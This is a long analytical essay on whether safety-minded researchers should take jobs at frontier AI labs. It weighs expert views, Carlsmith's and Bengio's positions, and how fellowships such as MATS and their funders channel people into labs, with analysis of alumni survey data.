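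Rogero also doesn't expect one more safety researcher to improve the odds by much. Another commenter replied that the improvement doesn't need to be large, and that raising a lab's chance of building superintelligence safely from, say, 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person.

A third commenter answered with a calculation, which assumed that nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem if they had enough time. The new recruit adds 0.01 percentage points to the lab's chance, but also speeds the lab up, which gives the nonprofits less time. The commenter argued that the recruit does net harm if the lost time lowers the nonprofits' chance by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

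The figure is correct if success by either group is enough and their chances are independent. The recruit's contribution then matters only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so it raises the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. The nonprofits' loss of 0.0025 points matters only in the 80% of cases where the lab fails, so it lowers the overall chance by the same amount.

If the nonprofits instead had only a 5% chance, the recruit could lower that by almost 0.012 points before doing net harm, nearly five times as much as with the earlier figures. So whether to join a safety team depends heavily on whether anyone outside the labs could solve the problem in time, which nobody knows.

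People on both sides tend to point out that one person's effect is small only when it helps their case. Expert 8, whose 1/6,000 calculation 80,000 Hours quotes, uses the point to argue that one more capabilities researcher does little harm, while Rogero uses it to argue that one more safety researcher does little good. If one person's effect is tiny in both directions, the decision depends on how the good compares with the harm.

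The last objection is that joining makes a lab look respectable. Outsiders may see that thoughtful, worried people work at a company and trust it more than they should. A recruit would then do some harm just by being on the staff, however good their research. Expert 3 argued similarly that each conscientious person who takes up capabilities work weakens the message that others send by refusing it.

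Employees can reduce this effect by saying publicly what they think of their employer. Hubinger and Marks did so, and Hubinger's statement is hard to read as an advertisement. But many employees will never speak publicly, and outsiders can't tell whether they approve of the company or have private reservations.

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith discussed most of these objections publicly in November 2025, between leaving Coefficient Giving and starting at Anthropic. He had worked for the funder since 2019 and led a team that examined the beliefs behind its AI grants. He wasn't sure Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to be worth finding out.

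His reasons are partly personal. He sees designing an AI's character as both a philosophical and a technical problem, and thinks his background suits him to it. He had also been writing about the AI companies from the outside for years and wanted to see how accurate his picture of them was.

Carlsmith raises a serious objection to his own project. He says that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, since it's much easier to write down that an AI must not take over the world than to build one that complies. He gives this objection some weight, but he thinks an obedient system could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions. The line between obeying and disobeying may often be unclear too, and the instructions could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

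He believes that Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He says this comparison can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be doing safety work at places that now struggle to recruit.

Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on this judgement. He says that, as a first approximation, employees strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so someone at a harmful institution should expect to do harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect. He knows people doing safety-focused work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

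He also considers the view that safety-motivated people should concentrate on restraining AI development, which may be easier from outside the companies. He supports restraint, but thinks part of its purpose is to buy time for technical safety work, so somebody has to do that work. An AI company is also well placed to do some of the things that would help bring restraint about, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing them at a heavy cost to its business.

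Carlsmith admits that his move to Anthropic could make people trust the company too much, and says he wrote the essay partly to prevent that. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. Most recruits can't negotiate terms like these.

In the same essay, Carlsmith gives a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own. One reader commented that this reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections and the answers differently.

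The second reader seems right, because most of Carlsmith's concessions are about whether anyone should build superintelligence, while he had to decide what to do when several companies were already building it. The first reader made a better point in suggesting that Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he keeps the details private, so readers can't judge that part of his decision.

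In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's move, a reader raised a separate objection about money, asking why he was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. He recognised that this left some risk of distorted incentives, which declining the shares would have reduced further.

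### Capabilities jobs taken to learn

None of this does much to justify taking a capabilities job. People usually defend taking one as a way to build career capital, arguing that what a junior researcher learns for later safety work should outweigh their small effect on the pace of AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, attacked this argument on 80,000 Hours' own podcast in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 interview released before 80,000 Hours rewrote its advice. He did not object to people joining a lab's safety team after checking that the work is real. But he called it "just indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger to directly build frontier AI to gain career capital.

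Mowshowitz estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were directly pushing the frontier forward in dangerous ways. At almost any other company that builds things with AI, a person could learn a lot while contributing orders of magnitude less to the problem. If so, people can learn without accepting the harm of working at a lab. Mowshowitz also doubted that career capital matters much in AI, where people with real skill can show it directly, and thought that few people who left a lab after three years would still have the aims they arrived with.

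Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that 80,000 Hours considered the question complicated. He said its advisers broadly agreed on most career questions but were "all across the map" on this one, and that some people whose judgement he respected thought it insane to turn down almost any job at a lab. Mowshowitz claimed to be a moderate because some reasonable people think nobody should have anything to do with the labs.

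Another objection, from Rogero, is that labs now hire so selectively that anyone who gets a machine learning research job at one is probably good enough to do high-quality research elsewhere. He adds that labs are chaotic and offer little mentoring. This weakens the argument considerably, although even an excellent researcher may learn things about training very large models that few other employers could teach.

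80,000 Hours published the replies to its consultation in full, without sorting them. Grouped by recommendation, they divide roughly as follows.

| Advice on capabilities work | Experts | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Usually acceptable | 1, 8, 10 | One person adds little, while the skills, contacts or influence are valuable |
| Acceptable on conditions | 4, 11 | It depends on guarding against value drift, or on building trust between labs |
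| Judge each project, often sceptically | 2, 6, 7 | Some safety research also advances capabilities, and some capabilities work is far more dangerous than the rest |
| Avoid, with narrow exceptions | 3, 5, 9 | Safety research is too far behind, and faster progress uses up the time it needs |

The experts in the top row also qualified their views. Expert 1 thought junior technical staff would probably do more good through what they learned than harm through what they built, but advised against raising money or creating excitement for a lab unless the person really backed it. Expert 8 hoped for more than learning, expecting safety ideas to come out of fields now counted as capabilities work, and wanted people who worry about AI to become prominent in those fields.

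Expert 4 thought it acceptable to take a capabilities job to learn, if the person stayed friends with people who worried about AI and kept reading about the risks. For someone who hoped to lobby from inside, the expert favoured only very senior jobs.

Expert 11 thought the main thing people could affect was whether the leading labs would deal with each other in good faith. On this view, a capabilities job is worth taking if the person can, without deception, lower by 1% one lab's estimate of the chance that another will betray it, but a 0.1% reduction might be too little. It's hard to see how anyone would measure this, and the expert advised people who couldn't judge their own effect to stay out of capabilities research.

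Expert 6 gave the most usable test. People should avoid work that removes an obstacle to much more powerful AI, especially work that makes training large models more efficient, "even if there is a learning or career upside", unless it clearly helps alignment or they can contain the damage. Expert 6 thought students could mostly stop worrying, because very few student projects matter.

Experts 3 and 5 objected especially to publishing, because once a lab announces an advance, competitors can copy it and investors get excited, so the harm spreads well beyond one company. Expert 3 would tolerate some capabilities research by an alignment-focused team that already kept its results secret, but warned that many teams promise to become secretive later and do so too late.

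The eleven experts' replies support the cautious 2024 rewrite better than the permissive 2023 review, which 80,000 Hours wrote using those replies. Only three of the eleven were broadly relaxed about capabilities work. The pretraining jobs that the labs most want to fill are the kind Expert 6 told people to avoid.

### Bengio's appeal to leave

In an appeal of October 2026, Bengio goes further than Mowshowitz and asks safety researchers to leave as well. Bengio addresses it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and begins by admitting to having assumed for years that any danger of an AI catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. Bengio now attributes this belief to motivated reasoning, because it allowed enjoyable work to continue. After the release of ChatGPT, Bengio could no longer believe it.

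Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that insiders can use their information and resources to bring about positive change. He says the letter doesn't judge people who stay, and he accepts that the companies' chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors.

Bengio thinks that safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model, and that it isn't slowing the race enough. He also rejects the claim that America must get to self-improving AI before China does, and the similar claims that American companies make about each other. He argues that no country or company is prepared to build such systems safely, which makes it less important who builds them first.

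That answers people who think their own company should win, but it doesn't fully answer those of Benton's former colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them. They can agree that nobody is ready and still expect the company to carry on without them, with a weaker safety team. Bengio's letter offers no evidence on how often a replacement would do the same work.

The appeal is more persuasive about what people could do after leaving. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work that month. LawZero needs time and people, so Bengio is recruiting as well as warning. His recruiting isn't a reason to dismiss the argument, but a researcher deciding whether to leave should compare the jobs on offer as well as the employers' motives.

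Coxon left the industry altogether, but Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of companies' AI systems. Benton thinks that people could build the technical means to slow AI development, but that the political will is missing and won't appear while the public can't see what happens inside the labs. On this view, an outside assessor can inform the public in a way that an employee can't.

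### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Experts 8 and 10 thought that one person barely changes the pace of capabilities research. Expert 9 thought that a few top researchers and engineers account for a large share of progress, so a very talented person who chooses safety work over capabilities work both slows capabilities research and speeds up safety research. Better evidence about how much individuals affect research output could, in principle, settle this.

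The experts also disagreed about how much the timing of advanced AI matters for safety. Expert 8 didn't believe that bringing it forward would reduce safety much at that stage. Expert 3 replied, in effect, with an example. Suppose an alignment problem takes twenty years to solve without human-level AI to study, or ten years with it, and humanity would survive for five years after such AI arrives. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. If the AI arrived in eight years instead of ten, a tenth of the problem would still be unsolved when the five years ended.

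In that example, capable AI doubles the speed of safety research, and rushing towards it still does harm. Rushing could instead help with a problem that researchers can barely begin to work on without advanced systems. Mowshowitz mocked people who say both that alignment needs better models and that it is already making good progress, but the two claims are consistent if the progress came from better models, as Wiblin had suggested. It therefore matters which problems are like Expert 3's example, and Expert 3 thought that few people could tell.

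Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information, including whether a person may do harmful work for the sake of a greater good. Expert 5 thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or draw more people into the race, whether one judged by consequences, by moral rules or simply "as a human being". 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even when somebody else would do it anyway, but does not rule out every harmful job.

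Another question is how much risk anyone may impose on people who haven't agreed to it. Bengio writes that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Carlsmith uses a looser standard, the level a prudent and well-coordinated civilisation would accept, but thinks every company trying to build superintelligence fails it. Part of Coxon's objection, as Stanciuc describes it, was that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Carlsmith agrees but still joined one of these companies.

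A person's view of the danger doesn't predict whether they will stay. Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and kept his job. They may disagree about what rival companies would do, or about what a person owes to others when the whole industry is behaving badly. But Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger works on alignment, so both could have made the right choice even if they agreed on those questions.

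## How fellowships, funders and community norms lead people to labs

Someone who finds these arguments evenly balanced may decide based on practical factors, such as who trained them, who will vouch for them and what their friends think of the job. MATS, a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London, publishes enough about itself to show how this works.

### Getting into MATS

People often reach a fellowship through friends who already worry about AI. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Only 2% named MATS, which was still new. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through organisations that recruit people into this work, so the results may overstate those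 organisations' influence.

Gabriel Wu's story, from the same essay, shows how such a group can lead someone to a lab. As a new student at Harvard, he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival. He went on to a training camp in interpretability and applied for an internship at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Later he ran Harvard's AI safety group, and several people convinced him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment. He says students in the group pushed him to apply for things and made sure he didn't get lost along the way.

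In 2023, MATS fellows still generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, according to *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023). Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS with Christian Smith, wrote that the programme advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on job boards including 80,000 Hours', and on the forums LessWrong and the EA Forum. He cited 381 answers to a question on that summer's interest form about where people had heard of MATS. He saw recruiting from these communities as a safeguard, because their members were more likely to care about the risks.

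MATS has since begun to advertise more widely. It sponsors the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and in an interview there, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said MATS had also sponsored the NeurIPS conference. Wider advertising should bring in more strong researchers, but probably also more people whose main interest is a career in AI.

Applicants to the winter 2027 MATS programme first gave two long written answers, took a 20-minute reasoning test and named two referees. According to MATS, applicants for empirical research then took one or two standard assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours, before applying to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors. The mentors interviewed people, set further tests and ranked the applicants they wanted. One earlier applicant, in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, recorded 31 hours of work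 and nine interviews in a single week, but thought most people spent less.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. Roughly 600 reached the mentors, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every eighteen applicants. These figures come from *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data. AI models did much of the early screening. For empirical research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical ability and 15% from soft skills.

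The formula has no separate term for wanting to reduce the risks from AI, although the first form asked about motivation. So after that form, applicants' scores depended mostly on abilities that any lab would want for safety or capabilities work. The scores may not have been very accurate. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained only about 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows.

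### Who the mentors are

MATS expected its summer 2026 programme to be its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Mentors also compete for places. According to a MATS post about the process, 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25, and twelve advisers rated them out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged seven or more, and took some with lower ratings to broaden the range of research.

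MATS calls this a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. The advisers included people from lab safety teams. MATS at first kept the advisers' names private, but named ten of the twelve after a reader objected that outsiders couldn't check a chain of anonymous people. At least two of the ten work at labs, Ethan Perez at Anthropic and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind. Nanda has also supervised about 60 fellows.

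Some MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and others come from nonprofits such as Redwood and METR or from the UK government's AI Security Institute. MATS does not seem to have published the share who work at the three companies, so it's hard to tell whether lab staff make up most of the mentors or are just the best-known ones.

### From fellow to lab employee

The shortest route from MATS to a lab is through a large group of mentors that MATS's *Summer 2026* calls the "megastream". At the start, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week and then submit their preferences. Whoever pitched the project usually becomes the fellow's main mentor. Fellows often get funding to finish the work after the programme, and the work usually leads to a paper with the fellow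 as first or joint first author. MATS says these fellows often end up in "long-term homes for safety research", such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. A more recent page, MATS's *Anthropic*, describes the group in almost the same way but calls it the "Anthropic Stream".

About 75% of fellows continue for another six to twelve months after the first three, according to MATS. A mentor at a lab may therefore work with a possible recruit for over a year before anyone discusses a job.

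Kidd said on the podcast that this is so valuable to a fellow because safety teams have money and vacancies but find it very hard to hire. They struggle because they are growing fast and need people who can soon lead others. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, he said, and one manager there had 18 people reporting to them. A MATS fellow can offer a reference from a senior researcher and a published paper, and has already got through a very selective process. A lab that hires a fellow it has already supervised takes much less risk than it would with a stranger.

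Fellows' skills also match what labs want. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in AI safety for MATS. Interviewees at labs most wanted experienced researchers who could work quickly through a large backlog of experiments, and almost every role at a lab required excellent software engineering. MATS reported that after its winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from a safety team within a year.

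Alumni also give the contacts some of the credit. MATS surveyed them in 2025 and got 123 responses. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. People whose careers had gone well were probably more likely to reply, and few could know which of these had got them hired.

MATS pays modestly by industry standards. The stipend rises to $6,400 a month for winter 2027, and MATS also covers up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. In 2023 Kidd wrote that MATS paid much less than an industry internship in order to put off people who weren't serious about safety.

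The pay gap appears after the fellowship. Kidd guessed in early 2026 that a junior software engineer at a lab would earn around $350,000 a year, and said that labs pay safety staff at the same rates as everyone else. He put pay for a research scientist at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, at $100,000 to $170,000. Some other nonprofits pay far more, but a fellow with offers from a lab and a nonprofit might still have to accept half the lab's salary to work at the nonprofit.

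### Anthropic's own fellowship

Anthropic also trains people itself. Its fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on safety questions that matter to Anthropic, on projects that its researchers suggest. They don't need a doctorate or experience in machine learning. They are paid $3,850 a week (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), more than twice what MATS offers. At that rate, low pay no longer deters people who mainly want a job in AI.

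Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety. If that share held for all 200 fellows, about 70 people would have joined this way. In one of the company's job adverts, the share of fellows in previous cohorts who received a full-time offer is given as 25–50%, and in another as over 40%. The figures could all be right, since some people turn offers down and the adverts may cover different cohorts. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that programmes' published figures often differ between their own pages, and put this down to evidence changing over time. On any of these figures, the fellowship is a major way into the company, and Anthropic means it to be. An earlier advert asked for people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and would be interested in a full-time job there.

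The fellowship may be moving away from its original purpose. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today*, a university careers notice, lists tracks for the January 2027 cohort in machine learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning, alongside the safety and security tracks. We can't tell from the names what the fellows will work on, but performance engineering usually means making models train or run faster, which is close to the work that even fairly relaxed advisers have told safety-motivated people to avoid. A student who knows the programme as a safety fellowship would do well to check what each track involves.

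### Who pays, and the ties critics raise

MATS received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, according to its *Financial Transparency*, and about $20.0 million of that (96%) came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The largest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team also include the BlueDot Impact courses, 80,000 Hours, the Constellation research centre in Berkeley and several university groups. So someone can join a student group, take a course, get career advice and do a fellowship, all partly funded by Coefficient Giving.

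The labs' donations to MATS are very small. OpenAI donated access to its products worth about $120,000 in March 2026, Google gave credits worth about $100,000 in 2025, and Anthropic gave about $35,000 in 2024. Their larger contribution is their researchers' time, which also helps them recruit. A philanthropist pays to find and train a researcher, a lab employee watches that person work for months, and the lab can then make a job offer. Nonprofits benefit in the same way, but they usually can't match the labs' salaries.

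Critics can also point to personal ties, such as Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president and Carlsmith's move from the funder to Anthropic. Financial ties may also become closer. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected Anthropic donors to give much more money to AI safety "very soon". If people who got rich from Anthropic shares start paying for fellowships, those who run the fellowships will have a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, even if nobody asks them to.

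This doesn't prove that the funder wants to send people to labs. In fact, the essay's author thinks that many of the people now joining large safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting or joining groups that bring others into the field. But a grant to MATS helps the labs recruit, regardless of what the grantmaker hopes the fellows will do.

### Which lab jobs earn respect

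The programmes treat a safety job at a lab as a success. The capacity-building essay includes testimonials from nine people whose work its author considers high-impact. Two of them, Wu and Nanda, do safety work at labs, and none of the nine does capabilities research. In May 2023, Kidd counted fellows who might go into capabilities work as a downside that he thought the other fellows' safety work would outweigh. A month later, 80,000 Hours told its readers that some junior capabilities roles might be fine, so the main organisations didn't share a single norm.

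Others disapprove of the safety jobs too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* calls helping with frontier research "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make", and says that people who plan to do only safety research at a lab misunderstand the lab's priorities. One commenter on the capacity-building essay hoped that recent recruiting would produce few new lab employees, which they called "a plus not a minus". A student might hear one mentor describe a job at Anthropic as the best outcome of a fellowship and another describe it as shameful.

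OpenAI seems to have lost standing after its safety staff left in 2024, and not only with the managers of the 80,000 Hours job board. Jan Leike, who had led the company's team on aligning superintelligence, moved to Anthropic, whose fellowship announcement now opens with his endorsement. When the podcast's host asked Kidd to name some prominent mentors, he mentioned several people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind but nobody at OpenAI. This is weak evidence, since he was speaking off the cuff.

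But MATS still listed OpenAI as a long-term home for safety researchers in 2026, and it accepted OpenAI's products that spring. People seem to have become more suspicious of OpenAI as an employer while still accepting that somebody should do safety research there, a view that Bengio's appeal also challenged.

It is unclear how many people hold each position. Coefficient Giving surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 about what had influenced their careers, not which jobs they approved of, and 80,000 Hours' consultation was too small to show this reliably. Forum threads are poor evidence because the people with the strongest opinions write most of the comments.

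### The argument about incentives

In the same discussion of the capacity-building essay, a commenter argued that some capacity-building is predictably very good for the world and some is predictably very bad, depending on where it sends people. The commenter thought it was bad to put people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or becoming personally more powerful, and good to put them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening with AI. The commenter admitted that this was only a rough test, and didn't say which programmes failed it.

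By this test, a stream that begins with a session run by Anthropic looks bad, and a programme for journalists or independent forecasters looks much better. A commenter on MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 programme had a similar worry, and asked whether the best thing a training programme could do was to serve as "an upskilling program for the scaling labs". The commenter wanted MATS to move towards AI governance.

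Kidd has partly answered this. At the time of the interview, about 10% of the programme was on governance, compared with 27% on testing models and 26% on interpretability. He said that MATS leaves such choices largely to a committee of 20 to 40 leading researchers and strategists, who have tended to rate governance proposals lower, and that other fellowships already specialise in governance. This is reasonable, but it won't reassure a critic of the labs much if the committee includes lab researchers, as the earlier group of advisers did. MATS has also begun to offer alternatives to working at a lab. In 2026 it added a track for people who want to found organisations, and it launched a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months.

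The programmes mainly reply that each extra person should matter more in safety, since far fewer people work on it than on capabilities. One commenter on the essay illustrated this with invented figures. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, capabilities research grows by 5% and safety research by 50%, so the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. This helps if safety mainly depends on that ratio, but it helps less if the extra 500 capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward to a date when the safety problem is still unsolved, even with more people working on it.

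In 2023, Kidd thought that an additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers. He said many capabilities researchers did pointless things like image generation. In the 2026 discussion, a commenter from MATS put the figure closer to 100 but didn't think 10 was crazy. The commenter also said that MATS alumni in safety roles outnumbered those in capabilities roles by eight to one.

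A MATS graduate who does capabilities work at a frontier lab is not a typical capabilities researcher, and probably speeds up AI much more than somebody working on image generation. But by the reply's lower figure, each safety researcher is worth 10 typical capabilities researchers. The eight safety researchers are then worth 80, so the one graduate who went into capabilities would have to speed up AI as much as 80 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out the benefit.

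The calculation depends much more on whether the eight are doing safety work. Kidd himself said on the podcast that "all safety work is capabilities work". Another commenter on the essay suggested that a lot of alignment research might make current models more reliable, and so more useful, without helping anyone control much more intelligent ones. If so, some of the eight should be counted as advancing capabilities instead.

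Counting job titles also can't settle the concern about incentives, because a title doesn't show whether someone's values have drifted. Fellowships could check for this by following their alumni for several years and comparing how often those who joined labs and those who joined nonprofits later moved into capabilities work.

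## Where fellowship alumni work now

The only available data seem to be a survey by MATS, an independent researcher's count of alumni from nine fellowships, and some later MATS figures that come with little explanation. In all three, most alumni work in safety. The share working on capabilities is much less certain, with estimates for MATS alumni ranging from about 1% to about 10%.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

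In October 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. 72 alumni responded, a rate of 46%. They answered in early to mid 2024, so the newest alumni had finished the programme about a year earlier at most.

Each respondent chose a category for their current work. About 35 of them (49%) were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad aims. Another 21 or so (29%) were doing alignment research independently. MATS's headline figure of 78% combines these two groups. One person (1.4%) chose "Working/interning on AI capabilities".

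The categories describe types of work, so a researcher on a lab's safety team and one at a nonprofit count the same. One respondent was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic and hoped to do useful alignment research there while gaining engineering experience, career capital and savings. This resembles the plan 80,000 Hours has described to its readers for years, and a later survey would count this person as working on alignment.

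MATS also printed what three alumni who chose "capabilities" said about their jobs. Its statistics include only one of them, because the other two first answered in September 2024, too late for the charts. One of the three wrote "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and another "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was working on start-ups meant to boost AI safety, at an incubator run by the investment firm Entrepreneur First.

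MATS explained in an erratum that it had originally listed five people. It removed two because they had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24 and so fell outside the survey. The correction was right, but those two had still been through MATS or were going through it, and had said that they worked on capabilities.

At least two early MATS alumni went to work on pretraining at a frontier company. This is better evidence for the third link of the acceleration claim than the headline percentages are, though it doesn't show that MATS caused either person to take the job.

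The headline figure leaves out at least one of the two pretraining researchers, and possibly both, because two of the three people answered late. If both are missing, the single "capabilities" worker in the statistics is the one working on safety start-ups, who arguably belongs in another category.

### The alumni who didn't reply

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 156 alumni in total, and 84 of them had not replied when MATS compiled its statistics. The share of all alumni doing capabilities work is then a weighted average:

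share of all alumni = (0.46 × share of respondents) + (0.54 × share of non-respondents)

Of the 72 alumni who responded to the survey, one (1.4%) did capabilities work. The survey has no data on the other 84. If 15% of them did capabilities work, that would add about 13 people, for a total of 14 out of 156, or 9%. The table shows the result for some other guesses.

| Guess for the 84 who didn't reply | Number of them in capabilities work | Share of all 156 alumni |
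|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, the same as respondents | 1 | 1% |
| 5% | 4 | 3% |
| 15% | 13 | 9% |
| 30% | 25 | 17% |

The rate may be higher among alumni who didn't respond. Someone who has left safety work has less reason to fill in a form for a safety programme, and someone who joined a pretraining team may not want to tell the people who trained them for safety work. But many people ignore surveys because they are busy, including safety researchers. The 30% row seems too pessimistic to me, but the survey doesn't rule it out.

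The late replies are weak evidence about the people who never answered, because those who answer a survey late sometimes resemble those who don't answer at all. Two of the late respondents had chosen "capabilities", compared with one of the 72 who replied on time. MATS doesn't say how many people replied late. The rate among them would be 20% if there were ten and 5% if there were forty, so the late replies do little more than make the top row of the table look unlikely.

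The 1.4% figure is also sensitive to chance, because it depends on a single person. If five of the 156 alumni were doing capabilities work and the 72 respondents were a perfectly random sample, the survey would still have found at most one of the five nearly a quarter of the time.

In May 2023, a year before the survey, Kidd thought it "very unlikely" that MATS would produce between one and five typical capabilities researchers per cohort, or 4 to 20 people over four cohorts. The three alumni MATS listed, or two without the start-up worker, are below that range, but the 14 people in the 15% example would be well within it. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether he was right.

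MATS could have narrowed the range considerably by looking up the 84 people online. Most researchers have a public profile or a personal website, and the search would take a few days.

### A count of 647 alumni from nine fellowships

An independent researcher did a similar analysis of a larger group, 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships. The researcher used AI tools to extract information from their profiles rather than asking them what they did. The largest groups were from MATS (218), GovAI (118) and ERA (84), and the rest were from Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBS, IAPS and Tarbell.

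A reader asked what share of these people worked at frontier labs, at which labs and in which roles, and called this the biggest unanswered question. The researcher estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier labs but not explicitly on a safety team. The researcher offered to look at it again, but didn't break the 30 down by lab or role in the reply.

This method has an advantage over the MATS survey because it doesn't depend on alumni choosing to reply. But the researcher produced the numbers quickly, had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and described the process as "eyeballing it a bit". The researcher considers the results directional.

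The estimate also doesn't measure exactly what the acceleration claim is about. A person who works at OpenAI outside its safety teams might train models, but might also work on policy, recruitment or the company's accounts, so some of the 30 probably have little direct effect on capabilities. It also leaves out everyone on a safety team, including any whose research mostly improves the company's products.

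About 210 of the 647 people came from GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which mainly prepare people for policy work, or from Tarbell, which trains journalists. Few of them could get a pretraining job if they wanted one. If none of the 30 came from these four programmes, the share among the rest would be about 7% rather than 4.5%.

The profiles also include people who were still on a fellowship. They hadn't yet had the chance to choose a lab, so counting them lowers the estimate. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 of them had done one afterwards. Someone in a second fellowship is working on safety, but it is too early to say where they will work after it.

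The researcher's dataset covers 218 MATS fellows, fewer than half of the 446 the programme reported by about the start of 2026. Later cohorts explain some of the difference. The researcher may also have missed people who were harder to find, and it is unclear which way that would change the result.

### What MATS reported later

In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. In another notice for the same programme, MATS gave the first figure as about 80% of "alumni", without the pre-2025 limit, immediately after stating that it had had 446 fellows in total.

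The product of those numbers, about 357, may not be the number of MATS alumni who work in safety. If the share working in safety covers only people who graduated before 2025, it leaves out several recent cohorts, many of whose members would still have been finishing their MATS projects.

The 80% isn't really comparable with the 78% in the 2024 survey, although the numbers are close. The 80% includes security work, which the earlier categories didn't mention, and it may or may not include people doing independent research. MATS didn't explain in these notices how it traced people, or what it did with those it couldn't find. If it left them out of the total, 80% is probably too high.

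Neither notice includes a figure for capabilities work. The only later figure is the 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities roles that the commenter from MATS gave in the 2026 forum discussion, taken from the programme's long-term career data.

If 80 of every 100 alumni work in safety, then by that ratio 10 work in capabilities. The commenter wrote "employed", so the ratio may leave out independent researchers. If 20 of the 80 were independent, the ratio would apply only to the other 60, and 7 or 8 people would work in capabilities. Either way, the share in capabilities would be at least five times the 1.4% in the 2024 survey.

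This comment gives no definitions, totals or dates, but it deserves some weight because it comes from someone with access to the data and makes MATS look worse than the published survey does. Another commenter in the same discussion had just used the survey to argue that MATS sent only three people into capabilities for every hundred it sent into safety jobs. That ratio comes from one respondent in capabilities and 35 in safety, so one more in capabilities would have doubled it to six per hundred.

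The 8:1 ratio also fits the example in which 15% of the silent alumni did capabilities work, but it doesn't confirm that example, because the ratio could have worsened for other reasons. For instance, more alumni might have moved into capabilities jobs since 2024, or MATS might have started to define those jobs more broadly. MATS could presumably tell these explanations apart, since it has data on the same people over time.

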